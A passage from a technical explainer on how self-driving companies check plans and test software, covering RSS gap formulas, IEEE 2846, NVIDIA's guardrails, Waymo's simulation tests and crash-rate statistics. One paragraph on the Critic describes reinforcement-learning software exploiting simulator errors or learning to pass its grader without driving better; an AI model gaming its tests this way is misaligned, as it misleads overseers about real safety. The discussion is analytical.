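Waymo's other recent material doesn't fill these gaps. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a set of conference slides by the head of Waymo's machine-learning platform, lists the Foundation Model's inputs and outputs but leaves out the validation layer. The abstract of a Waymo safety talk at the May 2026 Embedded Vision Summit covers sensors, simulation and the company's safety framework, but doesn't describe how the validation layer works. One Waymo patent in an August 2026 listing by the patent database IPqwery concerns responding to a hypothetical road user hidden from view. That would help with a child behind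 an SUV, but a patent doesn't show that the company's cars use the invention.

Waymo doesn't say in any of this material whether the layer computes reachable sets, how hard it assumes other drivers might brake, what the car does after a rejection, or how often rejections occur. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the layer provides a guarantee under stated assumptions, as the Munich checker does, or a second check that is usually right.

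### Mobileye's formula for a safe gap

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, has published its rules in far more detail. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which expresses the legal duty to take reasonable care in mathematical terms. A car that follows RSS should never cause a crash, though it can still be involved in one.

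RSS starts from five common-sense rules. A driver should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on right of way when someone else fails to yield. A driver should also take care where the view is limited, and avoid a crash whenever they can do so without causing another.

The first rule becomes a formula for the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + a_acc ρ)² / (2a_own) − v_f² / (2a_front)

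Suppose the rear car is traveling at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. In the worst case, the front car brakes at a_front, the hardest braking the rear car allows for. During the response time ρ, the rear car may still be accelerating at up to a_acc. It then brakes at a_own or harder until it stops. The safe gap is the farthest the rear car could travel before stopping minus the front car's stopping distance, or zero if the result is negative.

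Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s² (a_front). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² (a_acc) during a 1-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s² (a_own). During the response time, it covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s. It needs another 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres, or 2.8 seconds at 20 m/s. The two-second gap usually recommended to human drivers would be 40 metres at that speed.

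The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 40.4 m |
| Own braking of 6 m/s² | 36.3 m |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 81.5 m |

Pek and Althoff's formula for the distance to brake, given earlier, is the same except that it leaves out acceleration during the response time. Without that term, the gap in the example would be 45 metres.

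When the gap falls below d_min, RSS classes the situation as dangerous and prescribes a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate at no more than a_acc during the response time, and must then brake at a_own or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always responds this way never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't brake harder than a_front or drive backwards.

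For each nearby car, the software calculates the highest acceleration the rules allow, then uses the lowest of these values. This keeps the computation small, but it works only because the rules never conflict. If RSS also required a driver to speed up when someone approached quickly from behind, that could conflict with the rule to brake for the car in front. The software would then have to consider all the cars together.

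### Are common-sense assumptions enough?

Pek and Althoff raise two objections to RSS. It assumes that other people follow common-sense rules, which they may not do, so it can't give strong guarantees. It also lacks a formal specification, which makes it hard to verify a car's trajectories while it drives.

Mobileye had answered both criticisms before Pek and Althoff published them. On the first, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that nobody could drive while allowing for the worst that others might do. A driver who thought the car in front could stop instantly would have to keep the 81.5-metre gap in the table, as if that car were a stationary object. They accept that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than a_front, and they want regulators to set reasonable values for such limits.

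This is a fair defence, and the Munich method also depends on assumed limits. The main difference is that the Munich checker covers every lawful movement within its limits, including those no sensible driver would make.

Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019) argued that a car can comply with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) without heavy computation. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) pointed out that RSS had equations of motion but no logical statement of its rules, so nobody could formally derive their consequences. The paper supplied one in a logic of obligations and permissions.

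*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) went further by translating RSS into the language of KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The researchers proved that cars obeying the model don't collide lengthwise, and compiled the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof. This answers Pek and Althoff's second objection for one car following another. The proof doesn't cover sideways movement, which RSS also needs for lane changes.

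### A standard without numbers

If safety depends on what a car assumes about other people, companies need some agreement on those assumptions. In April 2022, IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, issued IEEE 2846 for this purpose. The standard covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which an overview from IEEE (2022) defines as behaviour that is technically possible and occurs at a credible or measurable rate.

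The standard covers a set of common situations and lists the limits that a safety model must take into account in each. When a car is following another vehicle, for example, the model must include an assumption about the hardest that vehicle will brake. At a junction with a blocked view, it must include assumptions about road users who might be hidden. One example in the overview pairs a planner with a trajectory monitor, which confirms that each planned path takes the assumptions into account.

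But the standard lets developers choose the numbers. Two companies could both comply even if one assumed that the car in front brakes at no more than 5 m/s² and the other allowed for 10 m/s², the figure in German regulations. In the RSS example, the first company's cars would keep a gap of 41.5 metres and the second's would keep 61.5 metres.

Choosing a maximum speed to assume for pedestrians is harder still. IEEE's working group reviewed published measurements and found maximum speeds of 1.8 m/s for walking, 4.0 m/s for jogging and 12.4 m/s for running across a junction, which is about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. A car that allowed for 12.4 m/s near every pavement would barely move, but a limit of 1.8 m/s would not account for anyone who runs.

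A companion document from 2024 gives guidance on finding suitable values. According to the IEEE working group's page, the standard also doesn't cover perception errors or guarantee overall safety, so it is best understood as a list of questions that every developer has to answer.

Competing companies wrote the standard together. According to a June 2022 status report from IEEE, Francesca Favarò of Waymo became acting chair when Jack Weast left the post for a new position at Intel, then Mobileye's parent company. The secretary came from Uber. Waymo has helped decide which assumptions companies should make, but it has not published the values that its own validation layer uses.

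### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

NVIDIA, which supplies chips and driving software to car makers, published its own rules in March 2019. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) starts from a "safety procedure" for each road user. For a car, this usually means braking firmly to a stop while following the lane.

Each car also has a "claimed set" of all the places and times it could occupy if it braked at least as hard as the procedure requires and at most as hard as physically possible. Before two claimed sets overlap, both drivers must start their safety procedures or do something at least as good. A car's claimed set doesn't grow while it carries out the procedure, so if everyone starts in time, the sets never overlap and the cars never touch.

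For two cars driving towards each other, the critical moment comes when the gap equals the sum of their stopping distances. When one car follows another, only the rear driver has to act, since braking by the front car wouldn't help.

To model how a pedestrian might avoid a collision, the software can assume that they may run in any direction as fast as possible, which makes the car cautious. At blind corners and behind parked cars, the software assumes there are hidden people wherever they could reasonably be. The speed engineers assume for these people determines how much the car slows down.

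Mobileye called NVIDIA's Safety Force Field a close replica of RSS under new names, and complained that NVIDIA's paper gave only one simple example of a safety procedure. The two methods are similar when one car follows another. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the front car brakes at 8 m/s², and the rear car responds instantly and brakes at 4 m/s², both methods give a minimum gap of 25 metres. NVIDIA adds margins for reaction time and for errors in other parts of the software.

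The methods differ more when a car merges into slow traffic. A car that edges diagonally into a queue is neither clearly ahead of the car behind it nor clearly to one side. Nistér and colleagues point out that a method forbids this move if it measures the distances along and across the road separately and requires at least one to be safe. The Safety Force Field evaluates both directions together and can allow the move.

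### NVIDIA's second driving system

NVIDIA's current design runs two complete driving systems side by side. The first is Alpamayo, an end-to-end model that takes in video and reasons about what to do. The version NVIDIA released to researchers has 10 billion parameters, according to Constellation Research. The second system is a conventional one with its own perception and planning, and NVIDIA describes it as safety-certified.

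In a diagram from an NVIDIA product brief (2025), sensor data goes to both systems. Safety guardrails then assess the end-to-end model's plan, using information about anomalies and uncertainty, and the car follows either the validated plan or a fallback plan. In a June 2026 text republished by Self Driving Cars 360, NVIDIA described the guardrails as deterministic and rule-based, with their own perception and automatic emergency braking.

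In principle, NVIDIA's use of a conventional system alongside Alpamayo handles the problem of shared perception better than anything Waymo has disclosed. If Alpamayo misses a pedestrian, the conventional system may still detect the person and reject the plan. But the two systems share sensors, so a dirty camera or a parked SUV blocking the view could affect both. Their neural networks may also fail to recognize the same unusual objects, and NVIDIA doesn't report how often both miss the same one.

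NVIDIA's product page and brief don't mention the Safety Force Field or state the rules that the guardrails apply. The brief cites figures such as more than 22,000 safety monitors and 7 million lines of safety-assessed code. These show that NVIDIA has done a lot of work, but they don't show which dangerous plans its checker would reject.

The design also has little track record without a human driver. The software debuted in a Mercedes-Benz CLA at what NVIDIA calls Level 2++, which requires the driver to supervise.

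### Zoox, Tesla and Wayve

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has described similar checks in patent applications. *Collision Avoidance System With Trajectory Validation* (King, Packer and colleagues, 2022) describes a secondary system that checks the primary one and can take control of the vehicle to avoid a collision. *Feasibility validation for vehicle trajectory selection* (Belo, Funke and colleagues, 2021) covers a narrower check on whether the vehicle can physically follow a proposed trajectory.

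A related patent shares three inventors with that application. Hudecek, MacGregor and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency validation for vehicle trajectory selection*, list four possible checks:

- **Consistency:** the new trajectory doesn't differ too much from the current one.
- **Feasibility:** the vehicle can get onto it from its present state.
- **Punctuality:** it arrived soon enough after the previous trajectory.
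- **Staleness:** the planner created it recently enough.

These checks mainly catch software faults, such as a trajectory that arrives late. At 15 m/s, a half-second delay puts the trajectory 7.5 metres out of date. But an up-to-date, smooth and drivable trajectory could pass all four checks and still hit a pedestrian, so the vehicle also needs a separate collision check like the one King and colleagues describe. As with Waymo's patents, the documents don't show what runs in the company's vehicles.

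Less is public about Tesla and the British company Wayve. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes both as developing end-to-end networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Such a network can be paired with a separate checker, as NVIDIA does, but this description doesn't show that either company has one. Electrek reported that Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, launched with human safety monitors in the cars, so a person could act as the check at that stage.

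Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety bar at its scale. This is relevant evidence because Waymo has the most driverless experience of any company in the United States, but Thirumalai gave no figures that would let others check the comparison. Axios also noted that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour Waymo.

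## How do companies test driving software in simulation?

Before its cars carry passengers, a company tests how its driving software handles thousands of different situations from beginning to end, mostly in simulation. The driving software runs on ordinary computers, and a second program, the simulator, supplies the road, the traffic and often the sensor readings. Waymo says its software has driven billions of miles in simulation.

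### From replay to generated worlds

**Log replay** is the simplest kind of simulation. Engineers run new software on a recorded drive. All the other road users repeat exactly what they did in the recording, so their behavior is real, but they can't react to what the new software does.

Suppose a car cuts in ahead of a self-driving car, which slows from 15 to 10 m/s. A van behind also slows and ends up 4 metres from the self-driving car's rear bumper. Engineers then replay the scene with a new software release that starts the same braking one second earlier, which leaves the self-driving car 5 metres farther back than in the recording. The van still follows its recorded path, so the replay shows it hitting the self-driving car, although a real van driver would have seen the brake lights and slowed down sooner.

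Replay can also hide a danger. If the new release leaves a bigger gap in front, a real driver in the next lane might move into it, but a recorded driver who stayed in lane will always stay there. The sensor data is also wrong, because the cameras recorded the street from the car's original position, not from 5 metres farther back. These mismatches grow as the new drive continues.

**Replay with reacting road users** starts from the same recording but lets a model control the other road users once the scene begins. *SimScale* (2025), a paper on training planners with simulated data, mentions hand-written rules for following the car ahead and neural networks that generate traffic. Either kind of model would make the van brake, but the result now depends on how the modelled van driver behaves. If that driver always brakes within half a second, the simulator will miss rear-end collisions that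 would happen on a real road.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo used "what if" simulations when its cars still had test drivers. After a driver took over, engineers simulated what would have happened otherwise. Waymo counted 47 collisions and minor contacts over 6.1 million miles in 2019, of which 29 happened only in simulation.

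Engineers create **constructed scenarios** without a recording. They describe a situation, such as a car cutting in, and set the gap, the speeds and how hard the other driver brakes. This lets them test events that a fleet might meet once in millions of miles. There are far too many combinations to test them all, so engineers have to choose which ones to run.

**Generated sensor data** lets engineers include perception in the test. A simulator can skip perception by giving the planner a list of objects, but then the test can't show whether the cameras would miss a pedestrian. *SimScale* describes three ways to produce the images. Graphics engines, like those in video games, draw the scene from a 3D model, but the result differs noticeably from real sensor data. Reconstruction methods build a 3D scene from a recorded drive and can show it from nearby viewpoints. Video-generation models create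 new footage from a map and boxes marking where road users should be.

### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how Waymo uses constructed scenarios. The tests cover urgent situations that someone else starts, for example by running a red light. Waymo tests sensor failures separately. Waymo (2022) wrote that it had run these collision avoidance tests before removing the human driver in Chandler, downtown Phoenix and San Francisco, and on new software releases since then.

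To find scenarios, engineers first list combinations of road users, road layouts and manoeuvres. They remove those that can't occur in the operational design domain or can't lead to a conflict. They then look for gaps by comparing the list with national crash databases, dashcam footage, Waymo's own recordings and SHRP2, a US study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 people. They also use these data to choose realistic speeds and accelerations.

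When Waymo prepared to expand from suburban Chandler to San Francisco and central Phoenix, it kept the scenarios that still applied and looked for how the new areas differed. Its cars met eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas, and in San Francisco they were 50 times as likely to meet more than 20 within ten seconds. Engineers added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk, or a person jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry. The final set had over 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist.

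Most of the sensor data come from a closed track, where Waymo's staff act out a scene with real vehicles or mannequins. Engineers can then change the other road users' positions and speeds in the simulator to turn a safe encounter into a dangerous one. They create the whole scene in the simulator if it would be too dangerous to stage or if the track lacks something it needs, such as a tram.

To check the scenario set's coverage, Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions from road testing in which a test driver had taken over and another road user had caused the conflict. The set did not cover 106 of them (25%), so engineers added more scenarios. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle pulled out of a parking space or driveway in an unexpected way. A quarter is a lot to miss after about six years of developing the method, though Kusano and colleagues emphasise that most events were already covered.

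### How the software passes

Waymo sorts the scenarios into 35 safety groups by the type of conflict and the other road user involved. It also scores two broad groups, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. In every group, the software must do at least as well as NIEON, a simulated human driver, on two counts:

- the number of collisions;
- the number of collisions likely enough to cause serious injury. The threshold is a probability of 5% for collisions between vehicles, 10% for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and 1.5% for children on foot.

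The groups prevent a good result in one area from hiding a bad one in another. A release that had ten fewer collisions with cars than NIEON but five more with cyclists would have fewer collisions overall, but it would still fail.

The first count leaves out collisions in which the ego vehicle is stationary or another road user hits it from behind. Neither count includes what might happen next, such as a second collision after the ego vehicle swerves into another lane. Waymo also doesn't weight the scenarios by how often they occur, so the results can't be turned into a crash rate. Estimating one requires the methods in the next section.

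Waymo's software met the criteria for San Francisco and Phoenix, but Kusano and colleagues don't publish the scores. They do report that in one group of scenarios with pedestrians crossing, the new release had more collisions than the previous one. The old software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new software braked earlier and harder. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious and made no changes, since the group still passed. That decision may well have been right, but it shows that engineers still have to interpret the test results.

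### The simulated human driver

NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict", models a driver who is always sober and always looking at the danger, which no real driver is. The hardest part to model is how quickly such a driver would react.

Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, reject the idea of a fixed reaction time. An influential earlier estimate put it at 1.25 seconds for brake lights, but people react faster when a danger develops quickly. Their model begins with what the driver expects, for instance that the car ahead will keep going. Someone watching a video of the event marks two moments. T₁ is the first visible sign that the expectation is wrong, and T₂ is when the danger has become unmistakable. In a rear-end conflict, T₂ comes when the angle that the car ahead takes up in the driver's view is growing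 at 0.05 radians per second. The time between the two is the ramp-up time, and

response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × (T₂ − T₁)

Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed, 30 metres apart, when the front car, which is 1.8 metres wide, brakes at 6 m/s². The angle it fills in the following driver's view grows at roughly 1.8 × (closing speed) / (gap)². This rate reaches 0.05 radians per second after a ramp-up of 1.8 seconds, which gives the model driver a response time of about 1.5 seconds. If the cars start only 15 metres apart, the ramp-up takes 0.8 seconds and the response time is 1.0 seconds.

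Engström and colleagues fitted the formula to 36 crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2 in which the driver was alert and watching the road. The correlation between ramp-up time and response time was 0.55, so the formula explained only about 30% of the variation between drivers. It did better on average response times from four driving-simulator studies, explaining 62% of the variation. In one of those studies, though, it predicted 2.4 seconds when the real average was 3.2 seconds.

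The method is slow and partly subjective because people have to mark the videos. Engström and colleagues therefore also sketched an automatic version, in which a neural network supplies the driver's expectations. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of such models, points out that Engström and colleagues fitted this version only to response times generated by the formula, not to human response times.

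After NIEON reacts, it brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², reaching that level in about 0.3 seconds. The simulator tries braking alone, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right, then keeps the best outcome. This makes NIEON harder to beat than a person, who has to choose before knowing the result. Waymo can raise the standard further by lowering the 0.63 in the formula, and it sets a stricter value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles.

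NIEON takes over only when the conflict begins, and it starts with the Waymo car's speed and position. It therefore can't show whether the car was already going too fast, which is the question the Santa Monica collision raised.

A newer model called ReD, short for Reference Driver, may help with this. Waymo developed it with Delft University of Technology, introduced it in June 2026 and now uses it to assess its software (Waymo, 2026). *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The model continually predicts several ways in which another vehicle might move, giving more weight to lawful ones. As events depart from the model's predictions and goals, a measure of surprise builds up. When this measure reaches a threshold, the model chooses a new plan, such as braking, swerving or both.

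The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of conflict, then tested it with the same settings on a third, in which a car fails to give way at a junction. It reproduced the main patterns in the human data. However, they programmed the traffic norms separately for each situation and assumed that the other vehicle doesn't respond to the driver's actions.

Waymo says ReD, unlike NIEON, can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, but its announcement includes no results for its own cars.

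### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo has published scores for a smaller set of tests. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) looked at every fatal crash in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other records. The researchers excluded crashes that Waymo's cars could not have been in, such as those on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, which left 72. They then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software, for a total of 91 simulations.

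In 52 of these, the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, and it avoided all 52. Much of this success is to be expected, because many of those drivers had sped, run red lights or failed to give way, which software that follows the rules won't do. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the test also can't reveal new kinds of crash that only a self-driving car would cause.

In the other 39 simulations, the software replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 32 collisions (82%) and made four less severe. The remaining three were unchanged, because another car hit the Waymo from behind.

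A follow-up compared the software with NIEON in the 16 cases that required hard braking or swerving. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, report results that Waymo first released in 2022:

| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Serious-injury risk removed | 93% | 84% |

According to Scanlon and colleagues, Waymo's software did better mainly because it reacted earlier. In all six cases where NIEON still crashed, someone turned left across its path, and in three of them NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact.

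A difference of two collisions in 16 could easily be chance. The researchers also ran each reconstruction only once, without testing how much the result would change if, say, the police had misjudged a speed by 10%. The figures describe software that Waymo used in 2021 and 2022, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The method could still be useful for testing new releases, especially if Waymo applied it to crashes in other cities.

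### The Waymo World Model

Reconstructing a crash or staging one on a track takes people a long time. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a neural network that can generate whole driving scenes. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive 3D worlds and was trained on an enormous collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Waymo wants to simulate things its fleet has never recorded, and its demonstrations include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant.

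Engineers can control the simulation in three ways.

**Driving actions** determine where the simulated self-driving car goes, and the model generates what its sensors would detect there. Engineers can use this to replay a real event with a different choice, such as checking whether a car that gave way could safely have gone first. Waymo says that reconstruction-based methods break down when the new route is too far from the recorded one, because the cameras never captured parts of the scene, but that its model can fill in those parts.

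**The scene layout** sets the road, the traffic lights and what other road users do.

**Language** changes the weather or time of day, or creates an entire scene from a written description.

The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into the camera and lidar data a Waymo car might have recorded at the same place. A more efficient version runs longer scenes, such as a car getting past a vehicle stopped in its lane.

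This greatly expands what engineers can test, but the model fills gaps in the recording with plausible guesses. If the car's sensors didn't record the area behind a parked van, the model has to generate what was there. An empty pavement would look as realistic as one with a child on it, so the replay can't establish whether going first would have been safe on that occasion.

### The Critic, and learning inside the simulator

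A fleet produces far more real and simulated driving than people could watch, so Waymo uses another set of neural networks, called the Critic, to evaluate it. According to Waymo, the Critic searches driving logs for poor or interesting behaviour and grades how well the car drove. When it flags a problem on the road, engineers create examples of how the car could have driven better and use them as training data. They then test the retrained software in the simulator, where the Critic checks whether the problem is fixed. The software must also pass Waymo's safety process before it goes into the cars.

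Waymo also uses the simulator for reinforcement learning, which trains the driving software to recover from mistakes that rarely appear in recordings.

But software trained by reinforcement learning will also exploit any simulator error that increases its reward. If simulated drivers always brake when someone pushes in front of them, the software may learn to push in. A later test with the same simulated drivers would show smooth, efficient merging, and the fault would appear only when the car met a real driver who didn't brake. Similarly, if the Critic helps to train the software and then checks the fix, the software may have learnt to pass the Critic's checks without driving better. Engineers can reduce both problems by testing with traffic models and measures that weren't used in training. Waymo doesn't say how much it does this.

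### What makes a simulated result believable?

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between something in simulation and its real-world counterpart. The gap can be in the images, the other drivers' behaviour, or how the car moves. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study at several companies, found that engineers judge a simulator by how well it suits its purpose. A simulator good enough for testing a planner may be useless for testing cameras, because reflections and shadows are hard to reproduce.

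For simulated road users, researchers measure realism by asking how well the simulator predicts the range of things people do. The best-known test is *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), a public competition. As *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), the paper on that year's winning entry, explains, a simulator receives the start of a recorded scene with up to 128 road users and has to continue it for eight seconds. It does this 32 times. The scoring program then works out how probable the real continuation was, judging by the 32 simulated ones:

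score = −(average of log p), where p is the simulated probability of what really happened

In a simplified case, a real car slows to about 8 m/s. If its simulated version does the same in 16 of 32 runs, p is 0.5 and −log p is 0.69. If it does so in only one run, −log p is 3.5, which is worse. The competition makes this calculation for speed, acceleration, distance to other objects and other measures, then combines the results into one realism score, where higher is better. A simulator in which everybody drives like the average person would score badly because real drivers vary.

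A high score doesn't guarantee sensible traffic, though. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compared several models of road users. The one with the best realism score, 0.755, collided more often than models that scored 0.725. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) notes that the competition scores only selected road users, mostly those that the sensors tracked for long enough, so strange behaviour by the rest doesn't lower the score. The score is also an average over mostly ordinary driving. A simulator whose drivers never ran a red light would probably score almost as well, but it would be a poor place to test collision avoidance.

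The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same software in it and on a real road or track. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared four set-ups: pure simulation, a real vehicle in a simulated environment, a real vehicle with virtual obstacles added to its sensor data, and fully real driving. Pure simulation understated how much real runs vary, because the simulated car moved too perfectly. Putting a real vehicle in the simulated environment fixed much of this problem, but the images were still unrealistic. Adding virtual obstacles to real sensor data gave the most realistic perception.

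Before each driverless launch, Waymo repeats about 70 of its collision avoidance scenarios on a track with the same software. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track and if, in most scenarios, the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment. These criteria allow the simulator to overstate the risk of a collision but not to understate it. For every part of the software, the simulator also assumes a slow computing time that the real car exceeds only 5% of the time.

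These precautions are sensible, but the comparison has gaps. Waymo can use only soft mannequins of pedestrians and cyclists in the real tests because the car may hit them, but 52% of the San Francisco and Phoenix scenarios involve vehicles. Comparing collision totals can also hide errors that cancel out. If the real car hit mannequins only in scenarios 1 to 5 and the simulated car only in scenarios 6 to 10, the simulator would meet the collision criterion despite being wrong about all ten.

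Waymo also ran the whole test set about ten times with the same software to see how much the results varied by chance. The number of collisions usually changed by no more than 1.5% of the scenarios in a group, which is five or six collisions in an average group of about 370 scenarios. A release that beats NIEON by only two collisions might therefore fail if Waymo ran the test again.

There is much less published evidence that generated sensor data is realistic. Kusano and colleagues write that a company relying heavily on synthetic scenes needs validated sensor simulation. Scanlon and colleagues say that Waymo validated its earlier simulator against measurements from a real vehicle, but neither paper gives validation figures. Waymo has published demonstrations of the World Model but no measurements. A useful test would generate copies of real recorded scenes and count how often perception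 misses a pedestrian in one version but not the other. This test needs a real recording, so it can't check a generated lidar scan of an elephant in the road unless a real car has recorded one. Waymo's announcement of the model doesn't mention radar, which its cars also use.

Even tests in a perfect simulator could miss problems if the simulator ran different software from the car. An engineer interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* warned that a neural network may behave differently after a company compresses and converts it for the car's computer.

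### Shared blind spots

Waymo builds the driving software, the simulator and the Critic on the same Foundation Model. It presents this as a strength because an improvement to the shared model can benefit all three, but a weakness could also affect all three. If the Foundation Model's training data includes few people in wheelchairs crossing between parked cars, the driving software may handle them badly, the simulator may rarely generate them, and the Critic may not detect that the car passed too close. The software could then do well in simulation without the tests exposing the problem.

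Waymo hasn't answered this concern directly, but several things it has described would help. Ordinary code can use the Foundation Model's list of objects to calculate whether two simulated vehicles touch, without a neural network. The onboard validation layer adds a separate check, although it may use the same perception as the planner. The World Model is built on Genie 3, which should also add information missing from Waymo's own recordings. But Waymo trained part of the driving software using Gemini, another Google model, and doesn't say how much Gemini's training data overlaps with Genie 3's.

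The best protection is evidence from outside the shared model. The fatal crashes in Chandler came from police reports, and the response times for NIEON came from human behaviour. Waymo says that no amount of simulation can replace the experience its cars gain when driving on their own. That experience includes events that nobody would have thought to simulate, but someone or something still has to notice them. The 106 missing scenarios were found because a test driver had taken over the car each time. Driverless cars have no test driver, so Waymo now relies on the Critic to find most of the mistakes that don't end in a crash or a complaint. Waymo could check what the Critic misses by having people review a random sample of the drives it didn't flag, but Waymo has not published the results of any such review.

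## How can the rate of rare crashes be estimated before launch?

Waymo's collision avoidance tests don't give a crash rate per mile. Measuring the rate of serious crashes by driving and counting them would take far more driving than any company can do before launch.

### Driving until the numbers are convincing

Suppose a self-driving car causes r deaths per mile on average. If the deaths are independent of each other, the chance of driving n miles without one is

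e^(−rn)

This chance falls to 5% when rn reaches about 3. After n miles without a death, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that

r < 3/n

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least that safe, a company would need them to drive n miles without a death, where 3/n equals that rate. This gives n ≈ 275 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

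The requirement of 275 million miles assumes that no one dies. If one person does, it rises to about 435 million miles. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would be involved in three deaths on average over 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without one. To have an 80% chance, it would need to be about 13 times as safe.

Showing that a car is somewhat better than human drivers takes much longer. If H is the human rate and r the car's true rate, the distance needed is

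n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − r))²

The test is designed to have at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the car safer, and an 80% chance of passing a car that really is safer. If the car is 20% safer than human drivers, the test requires about 11 billion miles of driving. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the car about 99. Chance typically moves a count of 99 by about 10 either way, so the gap of 25 is just large enough to be convincing. For a car 5% safer, the required distance is 215 billion miles.

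Less serious events are more frequent, so they need fewer miles:

| Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed to match it | Miles needed to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

However, a low rate of minor crashes doesn't prove a low rate of deaths. A car could almost never scrape a bumper and still occasionally fail to see a pedestrian at 40 mph. The death rate for human drivers also changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and a car with that same rate in 2013 would have been much less safe than human drivers.

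Fleets have grown since 2016, and Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in 2026. But it drove most of those miles after launch, with members of the public in and around its cars.

All these calculations assume that r stays the same, but a software update can change it. Suppose a company drives 255 million miles, installs a new release and drives another 20 million, all without a death. The total is 275 million miles, but a release ten times as deadly as human drivers would still have about a one-in-nine chance of covering its 20 million miles without a death. From those 20 million miles alone, the company could say only that the new release's rate is below 15 deaths per 100 million miles. To count the older miles as well, it needs some other reason to believe that the update didn't make the car more dangerous. Kalra and Paddock point out that verifying a change in performance from road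 data alone takes many millions of miles.

### Making crashes common, then correcting for it

A simulator can cover more miles than a fleet, but it still needs many miles to measure the rate of rare crashes. Suppose the software would crash 3 times per million miles. A random count of 100 typically varies by about 10, so engineers need roughly 100 crashes, or 33 million simulated miles, to estimate the rate with a relative error of 10%. If they stop after 10,000 miles, there is a 97% chance that they will have seen no crashes and will estimate the rate as zero. *Safe Start* (2026), a paper on making decisions under extreme risks, identifies this as the basic weakness of plain simulation when a probability is tiny.

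Importance sampling gets around this. Engineers simulate dangerous events more often than they occur, then give each crash a weight that corrects for the exaggeration:

estimated rate = (1/N) × the sum of c(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over N simulated miles

Here xᵢ is everything the other road users do during simulated mile i, and c(xᵢ) is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. P is the probability of that behaviour in ordinary traffic, and q is its probability in the simulator. The ratio P/q is the weight.

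For example, suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles, and the software crashes in 3% of those cases. That makes 3 crashes per million miles. Engineers set the simulator so that someone cuts in dangerously in one mile out of three. The car now crashes about once every 100 miles, and each crash has a weight of

(1/10,000) / (1/3) = 0.0003

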